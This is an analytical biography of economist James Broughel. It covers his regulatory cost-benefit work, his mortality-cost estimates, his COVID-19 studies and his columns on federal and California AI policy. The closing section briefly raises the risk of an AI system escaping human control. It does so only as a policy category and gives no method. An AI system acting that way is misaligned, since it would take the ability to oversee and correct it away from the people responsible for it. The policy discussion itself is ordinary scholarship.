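# James Broughel's career in regulatory economics and his writing on AI policy

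## Education, posts and the basics of regulatory economics

James Broughel is an American economist who studies what government regulation costs and how officials decide whether a rule is worth having. He has spent most of his career at policy research institutes that favour free markets. Since 2023 he has also written about whether and how governments should regulate artificial intelligence (AI).

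### Career

Broughel took his BA and MA in economics at Hunter College, part of the City University of New York, and his PhD at George Mason University. The Foundation for Economic Education's author page, *James Broughel*, dates the doctorate to 2017. By 2014 he was writing for the Mercatus Center, a research institute at George Mason. *The Role of Regulatory Impact Analysis in Federal Rulemaking* (Morrall and Broughel, 2014) explained how federal agencies should analyse their rules. When Mercatus published *A Primer on Regulatory Impact Analysis* (Broughel, 2022) in May 2022, he was a senior research fellow there and an adjunct professor at the university's Antonin Scalia Law School. While at Mercatus he also wrote a book on regulation and growth and worked on the State RegData index of state rules. The Mercatus Center's *James Broughel* page now lists him as a former senior affiliated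 scholar.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a think tank in Washington, then hired him as a senior fellow. CEI's announcement described his focus as "innovation and dynamism". He joined after May 2022 and before 17 January 2024, the date of a comment he wrote for CEI on a stock exchange rule. During 2024 he was also a visiting fellow at the Hoover Institution, a policy institute at Stanford University.

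He appears to have left the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI) in May 2025 or later. A CEI profile page says he "was" a senior fellow, and it lists a column about North Dakota's oil industry that he cannot have written before May 2025. He then became a senior advisor in the Office for Fiscal and Regulatory Analysis at the America First Policy Institute (AFPI). AFPI's *James Broughel* page lists the CEI fellowship as a previous post but gives no starting date for the new one. No other biography gives a later post, and several are out of date. The *James Broughel* page at the Center for Growth and Opportunity in Utah still lists him at CEI and on an Energy Department advisory committee for appliance standards. *Details about James Broughel*, an entry in the economics papers index EconPapers, still gave Mercatus as his workplace in November 2025.

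His three main employers all argue for lighter regulation. Mercatus describes itself in Broughel and McLaughlin's *Principles for Constructing a State Economic Analysis Unit* (2018) as promoting "market-oriented ideas". CEI campaigns against federal regulation more directly. Fred L. Smith Jr. founded it, according to Ballotpedia's *Competitive Enterprise Institute*. When CEI announced Broughel's hiring, its president, Kent Lassman, warned that the regulatory state "threatens to overwhelm the everyday activity and opportunity of Americans". Former officials of the first Trump administration set up AFPI in 2021 to advance that administration's policies. The America First Policy Institute's *Policy Priorities* lists two of them, Larry Kudlow and Robert Lighthizer, as heads of its economic and trade work.

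All three rely largely on private donations, and American law does not require charities of this kind to publish their donors' names. Foundations connected with the industrialist Charles Koch have been major backers of Mercatus, and ExxonMobil gave money to CEI until the mid-2000s. This funding doesn't make Broughel's calculations wrong, but it suggests that the choice of what to count as a cost or a benefit deserves the closest scrutiny.

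### Permits, chemicals and small firms

AI was a minor part of how CEI promoted him. Its profiles described his *Forbes* column as covering "energy and cryptocurrency", and none of the eighteen items displayed there in mid-2025 dealt with AI. Seven dealt with environmental permits, the approvals a company needs from a state before it drills, builds or discharges waste.

He wrote three reports on that subject. *Pumping the Brakes on Reform* examined Michigan, where he found that useful efforts to make the permitting agency quicker and more accountable had largely stalled. *Laboratories of Bureaucracy* searched the states for improvements that others could copy, and *Frack to the Future* presented North Dakota as a state whose permitting laws are easy for applicants to use. Comparing states is a sensible way to study permitting, since they run different procedures under much the same federal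 law. But it is hard to generalise from North Dakota, because it has shale oil that most states lack, and new drilling technology would have brought companies there even under a slower system.

Broughel also criticised the Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS), an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) programme that estimates how toxic particular chemicals are and at what exposure. Other regulators use these estimates, so a single figure can affect many rules. Broughel described IRIS as a troubled programme that had quietly shaped environmental policy for decades, and he called on President Trump to eliminate it. When news came in 2025 that the EPA was preparing to close the research office that houses IRIS, he urged the agency to shut the programme "for good". Regulators would still need someone to produce toxicity estimates after a closure.

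He did his work on small business under the Hoover fellowship, which the Competitive Enterprise Institute described as part of a new research programme on small-business regulation. Economists worry about how regulation affects small firms because many compliance costs are fixed. A filing requirement that costs $20,000 takes 2 per cent of revenue at a firm with $1 million in sales, but 0.02 per cent at a firm with $100 million.

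AI is more prominent in AFPI's later biography, which describes his CEI work as a study of "dynamic sectors like energy and artificial intelligence". He therefore wrote his *Forbes* columns on AI and the report "Rules for Robots" as someone whose main subject was regulation in general. In them he takes for granted a way of judging rules that the federal government has used for decades.

### How the federal government justifies a rule

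Congress writes statutes, and agencies such as the EPA fill in the binding detail by issuing rules. Since the 1970s, presidents have required agencies to analyse the economic effects of the most important rules. Broughel recounts in the primer that Gerald Ford began the practice when inflation was high and many observers suspected that regulation was pushing up prices. The first analyses were called "inflation impact statements". Ronald Reagan made the system permanent in 1981. He required a cost-benefit analysis for major rules and had the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a small unit inside the Office of Management and Budget, check it. Bill Clinton replaced Reagan's order in 1993 but kept its core.

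Clinton's *Executive Order #12866* still governs the process. An agency must first identify the problem it wants to solve and ask whether existing rules helped cause it. It must then assess the alternatives, including doing nothing, and choose the one with the largest net benefits unless a statute requires otherwise. Net benefits include effects on fairness and on who gains and loses, and the agency may count effects it cannot express in money. It may go ahead only if it concludes that the benefits "justify" the costs.

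Rules likely to have an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more need the fullest analysis. The agency sends its draft and figures to OIRA, which normally has up to 90 days to review them and must explain in writing if it sends a rule back. The agency cannot publish the rule until the review ends or the time runs out. If the agency and OIRA cannot agree, the President or Vice President decides. Nobody can sue an agency for breaching the order, so its force depends on how much the White House cares about it. The 1993 text exempted independent regulatory agencies, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, from review. President Trump ended that exemption in 2025, and the White House's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) sets out what those agencies must now do.

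An agency produces a document called a regulatory impact analysis. Broughel says a complete one contains four things: the problem, the outcome the agency wants, the alternative ways of achieving it, and a cost-benefit analysis of each alternative. The problem is often a market failure, in which voluntary exchange leaves achievable gains unrealised. Cost-benefit analysis adds up a policy's gains and losses in money so that officials can compare alternatives.

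Suppose a dye factory discharges waste into a river, causing $12 million of damage a year to farms downstream. A filter costing $5 million a year would prevent $9 million of that damage. The farmers would gain by splitting the cost, but there are thousands of them and each would rather let the others pay, so the filter never gets bought, which is the market failure. A stricter treatment system would prevent all the damage and cost $10 million a year.

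| Option | Cost per year | Damage prevented per year | Net benefit per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Require the filter | $5 million | $9 million | $4 million |
| Require full treatment | $10 million | $12 million | $2 million |

The benefits of full treatment exceed its costs, but it is still a worse rule than the filter because it costs another $5 million and prevents only $3 million more damage. An agency that had studied only full treatment would have reported a net gain and missed the better option. Broughel similarly argues that defining the problem and considering alternatives may matter more than the final sum, and he complains that many federal analyses leave these steps out.

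### Circular A-4 and its two versions

The manual for such calculations is Circular A-4, which the Office of Management and Budget first issued in 2003. Broughel cites that version in the primer. The office replaced it with a new version in November 2023, under President Biden.

The largest technical change was to the discount rate, the annual percentage by which analysts reduce future benefits and costs to express them in today's money. The 2003 circular told agencies to use 3 and 7 per cent. The 2023 circular set a default of 2 per cent, up from 1.7 per cent in the draft, according to the article *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. A benefit of $100 million that arrives in fifty years is worth about $37 million today at 2 per cent, $23 million at 3 per cent and $3.4 million at 7 per cent. A rule against a slow-building harm can therefore pass a cost-benefit test under the 2023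 circular and fail it under the 2003 one, on the same evidence. The 2023 circular also recommended ways to give more weight to gains for poorer people and to count effects outside the United States.

The 2023 version of Circular A-4 applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to most remaining final rules from January 2025, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4* (2023). On 31 January 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14192, published in the Federal Register as *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), which directed the budget office to revoke the 2023 version and reinstate the one from 2003. By then, the 2003 version, which Broughel relied on in 2022, had been out of use for new proposals for eleven months.

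The same order told agencies to identify at least ten existing regulations for repeal whenever they propose a new one, and to bring the total cost of new rules for the year well below zero. This is a regulatory budget, which, unlike cost-benefit analysis, limits costs whatever the benefits. The river filter yields a net gain of $4 million a year, but the agency could require it only by finding ten rules to repeal and at least $5 million of savings elsewhere. Broughel had written for Mercatus on regulatory budgeting as a way to improve rulemaking. "The good, the bad, and the ugly", which he wrote for CEI, is a mixed response to a Trump order that revived ideas from the first term, very probably this one.

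### What the analysis leaves out

In the primer, Broughel offers a modest defense of cost-benefit analysis, calling it "better than nothing". He argues that any analysis combines questions of fact, such as how many deaths a rule could prevent, with value judgments, such as whose welfare counts and how much weight people in the future should get, and that agencies often present the value judgments as facts. The change of discount rate in 2023 and its reversal in 2025 support his argument.

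He also thinks OIRA, the office that reviews agencies' rules, has given presidents control over their agencies but has done much less for the quality of the analysis, because its political job usually takes priority over its analytical one. He suggests considering a separate office under the legislature. West Virginia has one, with an economist in charge and four fiscal analysts. Such an office would be free of pressure from the executive, though legislators have favourite rules of their own.

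Other critics long regarded cost-benefit analysis as a tool for blocking environmental and safety rules. The Regulatory Review's *Benefit-Cost Analysis Under Threat* (2026) disputes that, and cites work by the legal scholars Richard Revesz and Michael Livermore on how the method can support protective regulation. Greg Leiserson of the Tax Law Center at New York University wants to drop the requirement for cost-benefit analysis of rules on taxes, Social Security and other transfer programmes. In a proposal that The Hamilton Project's *Reforming regulation* announced for October 2026, he argues that the method's conventions make no sense for such rules and that applying them slows and distorts the work.

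Broughel's own complaint is that agencies mostly neglect opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative given up when resources go to one use, even though federal guidance mentions it. In the river example, the analysis recorded the filter's cost as $5 million because that is what the dye works pays. Suppose the company would otherwise have put the money into new machinery, and that each dollar invested this way produces goods worth $1.40 in today's money. The filter then really costs $7 million, and its net benefit falls from $4 million to $2 million. Full treatment costs $14 million, and its net gain of $2 million becomes a net loss of $2 million.

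In a footnote he goes further and rejects the textbook definition, except in special circumstances. Following the economist Martin Feldstein, he holds that the true opportunity cost is the value of what people would have done with the resources, which may not be the best use available. If the owners of the dye works would have spent the $5 million on themselves, the filter costs $5 million, even if machinery would have returned more. An analyst who adopts this definition has to estimate how much of the money spent complying with a rule would otherwise have been invested, which nobody can observe directly. The same correction applies to benefits. If the farmers invest the $9 million they no longer lose, those dollars are also worth $1.40 each, and the filter's net benefit rises to $5.6 million.

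## Research at the Mercatus Center: growth, mortality and the pandemic

### Growth rates and income levels

*Regulation and Economic Growth* (2017), which Broughel adapted from his doctoral thesis, uses economists' standard growth models to work out how regulation affects incomes over decades. In a Marginal Revolution blog post also titled *Regulation and Economic Growth* (2017), his supervisor, Tyler Cowen, admitted to bias but praised him in particular for separating one-off effects from changes in the growth rate. It appears to be Broughel's only book. He also wrote a chapter on energy efficiency for *Regulation and Economic Opportunity* (2020), a collection edited by Adam Hoffer and Todd Nesbit.

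His starting point is the Solow model, which Robert Solow and Trevor Swan both published in 1956. An economy in this model produces output from workers, capital (such as machines and buildings) and technology, which covers anything that makes workers more productive. Each extra machine adds less than the one before, so a country that saves and invests more gets richer but cannot keep growing faster for ever. In the long run, output per worker is

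Y/L = A × (s / (n + g + δ))^(α/(1−α))

Here A is the level of technology, g is its growth rate, s is the share of income people save, n is the growth rate of the workforce, δ is the rate at which capital wears out, and α is capital's share of income. Only A changes over time, so output per worker grows at rate g.

A rule that permanently discourages saving has a level effect: income ends up lower than it would have been, but then grows as fast as before. If α, capital's share of income, is one third, a fall in the saving rate from 20 to 19 per cent eventually lowers output per worker by about 2.5 per cent. A rule that permanently slows technological progress has a growth-rate effect, and the loss widens every year.

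The table compares a one-off loss of 2.5 per cent with a cut in growth of 0.1 percentage points for a hypothetical worker who produces $100,000 a year in an economy growing at 2 per cent.

| Years from now | No loss | Output 2.5% lower, growth still 2% | Growth of 1.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | $164,000 | $160,000 | $160,000 |
| 50 | $269,000 | $262,000 | $256,000 |
| 100 | $724,000 | $706,000 | $657,000 |

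The slower growth does as much damage as the one-off loss after about 25 years, and nearly four times as much after a century. (For simplicity, the one-off loss arrives at once here. Broughel cites estimates that a real economy takes about 35 years to get halfway through such an adjustment.)

The cost of delaying a technology also depends on whether it raises the growth rate or only the level of income. Suppose an invention would raise growth permanently from 2 to 3 per cent. If regulators hold it up for ten years, incomes will be about 9 per cent lower from then on than without the delay. If the invention would raise incomes only once, people lose ten years of the gain and then catch up.

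Broughel uses this to judge the precautionary principle, the view that a suspected serious harm justifies restriction before the harm is proved. He says officials should take the principle seriously, "but along a continuum". Caution makes more sense when the delay is short, the possible harm is large and the technology has few uses, unlike electricity or the steam engine. Economists call those general-purpose technologies because they spread through the whole economy and lead to further inventions. In 2017 he named nanotechnology and biotechnology as possible successors. The hard case is a technology with very wide uses and a potentially catastrophic downside, such as nuclear power. He says only that delaying it could be catastrophic too, because of the loss in living standards.

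Broughel writes that a single rule will rarely change the long-run growth rate, and that even most general-purpose technologies probably don't. American income per person has grown at about 2 per cent a year since the late nineteenth century, through very different policies. He worries instead about the accumulation of rules, which he compares to pebbles in a stream that make no difference individually but might stop the water if there were a million of them.

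Estimates of that cumulative effect vary widely. Broughel cites John Dawson and John Seater, who found in 2013 that federal regulation had taken about two percentage points a year off American growth since 1949. Over sixty years, that would have left output about 70 per cent lower than it could have been, which is very hard to believe. Bentley Coffey, Patrick McLaughlin and Pietro Peretto put the loss at 0.8 points a year since 1980. The Brussels think tank Bruegel reports their conclusion that the economy would have been about 25 per cent larger in 2012 if regulation had stayed at its 1980 level.

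Broughel and the economist Robert Hahn also surveyed studies that compare countries. According to the Mercatus Center's *Economic Regulation and Growth*, they found an apparent consensus that economic regulation reduces growth and productivity. Economic regulation usually means controls on prices, competition and entry to a market, so the finding applies much less to rules on pollution or safety.

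### Counting restrictions

To estimate the cumulative effect of regulation, researchers need to measure how much regulation there is. Dawson and Seater counted pages of the federal code. Mercatus developed RegData, which counts restrictive words instead. Broughel worked on State RegData, which applies the method to the states. Software searches a state's administrative code for "shall", "must", "may not", "prohibited" and "required", and counts each appearance as one restriction. In 2017 Mercatus found about 308,000 restrictions in New York's code, which had about 20 million words. The federal code had more than a million restrictions.

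The method is inexpensive and consistent, and anyone can repeat it. It is useful for checking whether a state's code is growing but less reliable for comparing states, because some states put rules in statutes that others leave to agencies.

A word count can't measure the costs or benefits of rules. An order to display a poster and an order to rebuild a dam may each contain a single "must". Some restrictions bind only the government, as when a department "shall" publish its fees. In the dye-works example, a sentence requiring the filter and a sentence requiring full treatment would each add one restriction, although full treatment costs twice as much and has half the net benefit. A governor who cuts a third of a state's restrictions may have removed a heavy burden, a valuable protection or a lot of text that no longer had any effect, and only a study of the particular rules can show which.

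### The mortality cost of spending

Broughel's work on mortality deals with individual rules. It is a form of risk-risk analysis, which compares the risks a rule reduces with those it creates. For example, stricter airport security after September 2001 made flying less convenient, and researchers estimate that road deaths rose because some travellers drove instead.

Broughel and W. Kip Viscusi, an economist at Vanderbilt University, studied how the cost of regulation can lead to deaths. Companies pass on the cost of complying with a rule through higher prices, lower wages or lower profits. People then have less to spend on doctors, safer cars and homes in safer neighbourhoods, and some die earlier as a result. If a rule costs enough for each life it saves, it will cause more deaths than it prevents.

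Viscusi (1994), in *Mortality Effects of Regulatory Costs and Policy Evaluation Criteria*, derived a formula for that threshold:

Cost per expected death = value of a statistical life ÷ share of an extra dollar that people spend on health

The value of a statistical life measures what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 workers would each pay $94 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $9.4 million to prevent one expected death. The model assumes that people spend on their own health up to the point where another $9.4 million would save one life. If they spend ten cents of each extra dollar on health, a $94 million loss of income reduces their health spending by $9.4 million, and one more person dies.

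*Death by Regulation* (Broughel and Viscusi, 2017) used that $9.4 million figure, which came from the Department of Transportation. It estimated that people spend between 7.6 and 12.5 cents of an extra dollar on health, which gave a threshold of $75 million to $123 million. The published version, *The Mortality Cost of Expenditures* (Broughel and Viscusi, 2021), updated the figures to 2019. Its abstract on the Mercatus page gives a range of $83.1 million to $133.8 million, with a midpoint of $108.5 million.

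At the midpoint, a rule costing $1 billion leads to about nine deaths, with a range of seven to twelve. The rule must therefore save more than nine lives to reduce deaths overall, which is a much easier test to pass than cost-benefit analysis. A $1 billion rule that saved twenty lives and did nothing else would reduce deaths by about eleven, but at $9.4 million each, the twenty lives would be worth $188 million, less than a fifth of the cost.

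Most of the rules that Broughel and Viscusi examined in 2017 passed. They looked at nine air pollution rules from the Environmental Protection Agency, and on average estimates none cost more than $24 million per life saved. They doubted those averages because the evidence was also consistent with the rules saving nobody. President Trump's January 2017 order restricting refugee admissions failed most clearly. An analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, had estimated its cost at $525.5 million per life saved.

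### Does losing income cause deaths?

Critics have long objected that nobody has shown how far lower incomes cause deaths. In 1992 the Office of Management and Budget held up an Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) rule on workplace air contaminants because its cost might increase deaths. The General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, replied that the budget office was relying on a correlation. Poor people die younger, but illness also makes people poor, and education may raise both income and health.

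Lotteries are a better test because chance decides who gets the money. One study of Swedish players found that winning reduced the probability of dying. A later, larger study by David Cesarini and colleagues found no evidence that wealth affected adult deaths or healthcare use.

Broughel and Viscusi reply that the harm from lost income may take decades to appear, especially when it affects children, so short studies of adults will miss it. They also say that their formula doesn't use the correlation between income and death, only the value of a statistical life and the share of income that people spend on health. They reason that a loss of income must cause some deaths as long as people spend some of their money on reducing risk and that spending works.

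The second reply addresses the charge of confusing correlation with cause, but the formula still rests on a causal assumption, that the last dollars people spend on health save lives at the rate implied by what they will pay for safety. If people who lose income first give up treatment that was doing them little good, the true cost per death is higher than $108.5 million, perhaps much higher. The Swedish finding on healthcare use is also a problem, because the formula depends on people changing their health spending when their wealth changes. Broughel's other work shows how uncertain the number is. In a 2022 study with Dustin Chambers, he used the statistical link between income and mortality to estimate a cost of $38.6 million per death, which would mean 26 deaths from the $1 billion rule.

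Broughel rejects the value of a statistical life as a measure of benefits, even though his joint estimate with Viscusi depends on it. In *Rethinking the Value of Life* (2020), he objected that it reflects only what today's citizens are willing to pay. Viscusi, whose career has centred on the measure, replied in The Regulatory Review with *Failing to Think Properly About the Value of a Statistical Life* (2020). He wrote that it was unclear how Broughel wanted to value lives saved instead, and that older methods based on lost earnings and medical costs had set the figure far too low.

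### The first wave of COVID-19

Broughel gave his alternative in *The benefits of coronavirus suppression* (2021), written with Michael Kotrous, a Mercatus colleague. They asked whether the stay-at-home orders and business closures that American states imposed in spring 2020 were worth their cost.

To estimate what would have happened without the orders, Broughel and Kotrous used a forecast that Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London published in March 2020. They chose a scenario in which sick people isolate, their households quarantine and the elderly keep their distance, but everyone else carries on as normal. Ferguson's team expected 1.1 to 1.2 million American deaths in that scenario, almost all before August. About 161,000 deaths had been recorded by 1 August, so Broughel and Kotrous credited the orders with preventing between 940,000 and 1.04 million deaths.

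They valued each of those lives at $338,000, the average value in today's money of what the people who died of COVID-19 would still have produced at work and at home. The average is low because most of the dead were old. The figure is $1.7 million for someone aged 25 to 34 and $138,000 for someone over 85. To estimate the cost, they multiplied an existing estimate of $5.1 billion in lost output per day by the 42 to 65 days for which the average state enforced its orders.

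| | Least favourable to the orders | Most favourable |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 deaths prevented | $318 billion | $352 billion |
| Illness and medical care avoided | $285 billion | $368 billion |
| Lung damage avoided | $27 billion | $40 billion |
| Deaths avoided through higher income | $3 billion | $5 billion |
| Total benefits | $633 billion | $765 billion |
| Lost output | $332 billion | $214 billion |
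| Net benefit | $301 billion | $551 billion |

The study's results clearly favoured restriction, even though the authors chose a way of valuing lives that made restriction look worse. At a standard value of $11.3 million per life, the lives saved would have been worth more than $10 trillion. The fourth line of the table comes from the research with Viscusi. The authors reasoned that because the orders saved more money than they cost, people had more to spend on their own safety, so a few thousand more of them survived.

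Because the method values people by what they produce, the death of someone who consumes more than they produce could in theory count as a benefit. The authors openly acknowledge this unpleasant implication and add that such lives have intrinsic value to family, friends and society, but the method gives that value no weight.

The weakest part of the study is the comparison with Ferguson's forecast, which did not allow for the public changing its behaviour as deaths rose. Phone data show that Americans were staying at home before their governors told them to. Broughel and Kotrous accept that if people would have kept apart anyway, both the benefits and the costs of the orders were smaller than they estimated. On their figures, total benefits are about $700,000 per death prevented, so at the highest cost estimate the orders would break even if they prevented about half as many deaths as Broughel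 and Kotrous had assumed. The study also leaves out earnings that children may lose later because their schools closed.

### OSHA's emergency rules

His next pandemic study was less favourable to restrictions. OSHA issued two emergency rules in 2021. The first, in June, made healthcare employers plan for and control COVID-19 hazards. The second, the *COVID-19 Vaccination and Testing Emergency Temporary Standard* (2021), followed in November. It made employers with 100 or more workers either require vaccination or have unvaccinated staff take weekly tests and wear masks. The Supreme Court blocked the second rule, and it never took effect.

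In *A Mortality Risk Analysis for OSHA's COVID-19 Emergency Regulations* (2022), Broughel and the independent researcher Andrew Baxter started from OSHA's estimates that its healthcare rule would cost $4 billion and prevent 776 deaths. After subtracting savings from avoided illness and death, they put the net cost at $2.5 billion. They used a threshold of $74.5 million per death, midway between Broughel's two estimates, and calculated that the lost income would at first cause about 34 deaths, far fewer than the rule was expected to prevent.

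They then extended the calculation over a century. They assumed that people would have invested 80 per cent of the lost money at a return of 7 per cent and reinvested most of the proceeds, so the loss grows by 5.6 per cent a year. The threshold grows by only 1.25 per cent a year, so the number of deaths they attribute to the rule doubles about every sixteen years. After 74 years it exceeds the 776 lives saved, and after a hundred years, by their estimate, the rule has caused 1,657 more deaths than it prevented. They do not discount lives, so a death in the distant future counts as much as one today.

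This result follows almost automatically from the two growth rates. Broughel and Baxter acknowledge that a rule with any positive net cost will eventually fail if the forgone investment grows faster than the threshold, however many lives the rule saves at the start. The calculation is also hard to reconcile with Broughel's book. In the Solow model, a one-off fall in investment has only a temporary effect, because returns diminish as capital accumulates and the economy gradually returns to its old path. Broughel and Baxter assume constant returns in the OSHA study, so the loss never fades. They concede that diminishing returns could make the long-run cost "rather modest", in which case the rule might never fail.

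Using OSHA's figures of 6,830 deaths prevented at a cost of $5.2 billion, Broughel and Baxter found that the vaccine-or-test rule would save both lives and money. But OSHA had left out the cost of the vaccines and of many of the tests, and its numbers implied that a third of infected workers would go to hospital. They thought 5 per cent was more reasonable. With these changes, the rule went from saving $7.9 billion to costing $950 million, so by the same compounding it would eventually increase deaths.

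The corrections to OSHA's arithmetic are the most persuasive part of the work, and Baxter and Broughel (2023) extended them in *A Revised Economic Analysis*, a second paper on the vaccine-or-test rule. It raised the estimated total cost to $10.1 billion and the net cost to $2.9 billion, and lowered the estimated deaths prevented to 6,003. The net cost is still only about $480,000 per life saved. At the $9.4 million per life that Broughel had used with Viscusi, those lives would be worth about $56 billion, more than five times the rule's total cost.

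## The 2023 columns on artificial intelligence

Broughel's *Forbes* column turned to AI in the middle of 2023. That March, an open letter had called for a pause in training the most powerful systems. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* recounts that two months later, hundreds of prominent people signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Broughel cited a more immediate reason for writing, the introduction of a bipartisan House bill to create a national commission on AI regulation. The bill followed weeks of warnings from what he called the "boisterous" community of AI doomers.

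### The case for the leading companies

In *How Regulating AI Could Empower Bad Actors*, from June 2023, Broughel argued that companies such as Microsoft and Google offer the best chance of a safe and ethical AI industry. They have money, expertise and reputations to protect, and he thought they were already leading on AI ethics and governance. If regulation held them back, he argued, someone else would build the technology. That might be China, but he thought Americans should worry at least as much about malicious people in their own country. He preferred known companies to unknown developers, some of whom might already be working in secret. He saw several reasons why a pioneer would want to do so.

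This argument is about relative speed, so it depends on how far ahead the leading companies are. If they are two years ahead of a hostile developer and a rule delays them by six months, they are still eighteen months ahead. The rule puts the hostile developer in front only if the delay is longer than the lead. Even then, a rival who copies the leaders' published methods or steals their models will slow down when they do. Training a leading model in secret is also harder than the column implies, because it takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Someone with bad intentions would find it easier to misuse a model that a respectable company had already built.

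Other opponents of strict AI regulation did not share his trust in large companies. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay on the site fast.ai, warned that rules in the name of safety could concentrate power in a few hands. It favoured open-source models, which anyone can inspect and adapt, because more people could then help find and counter threats. It also supported regulating high-risk uses of AI. Open models would also benefit the secretive developer in Broughel's argument, so the two arguments against regulation lead to quite different policies.

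### The 2023 AI executive order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and Broughel responded the next day with *Biden's New AI Executive Order Is Regulation Run Amok*. In his best-known line on AI, quoted in Reason's *Biden Issues 'A.I. Red Tape Wishlist'*, he wrote that the order "could well be" the biggest policy mistake of his lifetime. The conservative outlet Newsmax dropped the words "could well be", and Broughel's employer, CEI, repeated the stronger version in *AI Not Science Fiction and Can Wreck Our Lives*.

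Biden's executive order ran to more than 100 pages. Most of it required federal agencies to write standards, guidance and reports on subjects from housing finance to immigration. *The Biden Administration's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the order's approach to risk as more transparency, backed by testing, tools and standards.

The executive order's main requirement for companies was to report to the Commerce Department on their most powerful models. They had to describe how they were training a model and how they protected its weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The requirement initially covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetical operations, which was more than any model then on the market was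 thought to have needed. Owners of very large computing clusters had to disclose the clusters' locations and computing power, a provision that especially alarmed critics quoted by Reason. The smallest cluster covered could perform 10²⁰ operations a second, so at full speed it would take about twelve days to reach the threshold for a model.

Broughel's general complaint was that the order imposed rules before identifying the problem they were meant to solve. He objected that it used computing power and the number of parameters in a model to measure risk without offering evidence that they did so. They are crude measures, since a small model can be more dangerous than a large one. But a company knows before training begins roughly how much computing power it will use, and the high threshold exempted nearly every small firm.

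His best objection was that a company required to give the government its test results has an incentive to run fewer tests, and that staff who could be making a model safer would spend their time on reports. The size of this effect is hard to guess. *Reason*, which was just as hostile to the order, pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Meta were already red-teaming their models, so they evidently had their own reasons to test. The requirement would probably have deterred extra tests more than basic ones.

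He also dismissed the order's plans for watermarks, hidden marks that identify AI-generated material, because sophisticated forgers would remove them. He doubted that the reporting requirement was legal. Biden had relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant to help the government direct private production in wartime. Broughel thought President Trump had already stretched the law by using it to buy ventilators during the pandemic, and that demanding companies' private data went further.

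Several parts of the order addressed the danger he had described in June. Requiring disclosure of large computing clusters makes it harder to train a powerful model in secret, and the questions about protecting model weights relate to theft. CSIS also highlights new standards for federally funded work on biological synthesis, where a malicious user of AI might do the most harm.

Opinion on the order was divided at the time. Cynthia Rudin, a Duke University computer scientist who favours regulation, told Scientific American that it was "kind of what we were hoping for". The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Structural Challenges Loom for Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* predicted that the order would blunt innovation among the major companies, and said that a little of this was necessary but that the order went too far. It also warned that established companies had helped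 to shape the rules and that newcomers would find it much harder to enter the market. Reason likewise expected compliance costs to drive out smaller competitors.

That criticism is hard to reconcile with Broughel's argument in June that regulation would weaken the leading companies and leave AI to less trustworthy developers. If regulation instead protects the leading companies from competition, it is bad for prices and innovation, but by his own reasoning it also keeps AI with the more trustworthy developers.

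The order did not last long enough to test his predictions properly. Estrada (2025), in *Artificial Authority*, counts more than 100 agency actions that the order required, including the creation of an AI Safety Institute and guidance that the Office of Management and Budget issued in 2024. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring companies to report every quarter, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Three days later, Trump told officials to review what agencies had done under the order and to suspend or rescind anything that hindered his own policy.

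American companies released increasingly strong models during the fifteen months the order was in effect, which is hard to reconcile with calling it one of the most dangerous government policies in years. But Broughel worried most about the binding regulations that agencies might write later, and agencies never issued most of them.

### Accidents and deliberate misuse

Broughel developed the argument about bad actors in *Why Corporate Regulation Cannot Safeguard Against AI Existential Risks*, which probably dates from mid-2024. He divided AI's existential risks, meaning those that threaten humanity's survival, into two kinds. The first is unintended consequences, in which a system escapes human control and causes a catastrophe. The second is intentional misuse by people such as terrorists or hostile governments. He thought public debate focused on the first, which he compared to the *Terminator*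 films, and neglected the second, which he considered more pressing.

He applied this division to a Californian bill in *California's SB 1047 Won't Address Existential Risks From AI*, published in June 2024. The bill required developers of the most advanced models to assess them for "hazardous capabilities", be able to shut them down, and report safety incidents to a new state body. The state attorney general could seek penalties of up to 30 per cent of a model's development cost. Broughel praised the sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, for his concern, but expected the bill to do little about either kind of risk.

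Broughel argued that the science of making AI systems behave as people intend is still immature, so even a rigorous assessment may miss unintended consequences. He thought the shutdown requirement was among the bill's most sensible provisions, but noted that a shutdown switch on an AI system that runs the electricity grid would give hackers a target. This is the same kind of risk-risk reasoning he used in his work on mortality.

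The first point also counts against his 2023 column. If nobody can reliably predict what an advanced system will do, the leading companies can't either, so their expertise is less of a safeguard than he assumed.

Broughel argued that the bill would not prevent misuse because terrorists and hostile states will not obey a Californian law, and many of them are outside California anyway. That is true, but the bill did not rely on their obedience. It placed duties on the companies whose models they might use, and it defined hazardous capabilities largely by what a person could do with a model, such as making a biological weapon or attacking critical infrastructure. In the same column, Broughel accepts this approach for enriched uranium. He says it makes sense to restrict public access to it, a policy that works because legitimate suppliers follow the rules, whatever terrorists do. He sees AI as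 different because the threat is not obviously imminent, the benefits are very large and the United States is in a race with China.

Broughel wanted the federal government to treat dangerous AI much like terrorism. The armed forces and intelligence agencies would do more research on AI safety, specialised units would watch for threats and act before an attack, and allies would share information. This is a more active role for government than the 2023 columns suggest, and it fits his view that hostile developers are the main problem. But intelligence agencies would need to know who has large computing clusters and how well companies protect their models, information the 2023 order had required companies to supply.

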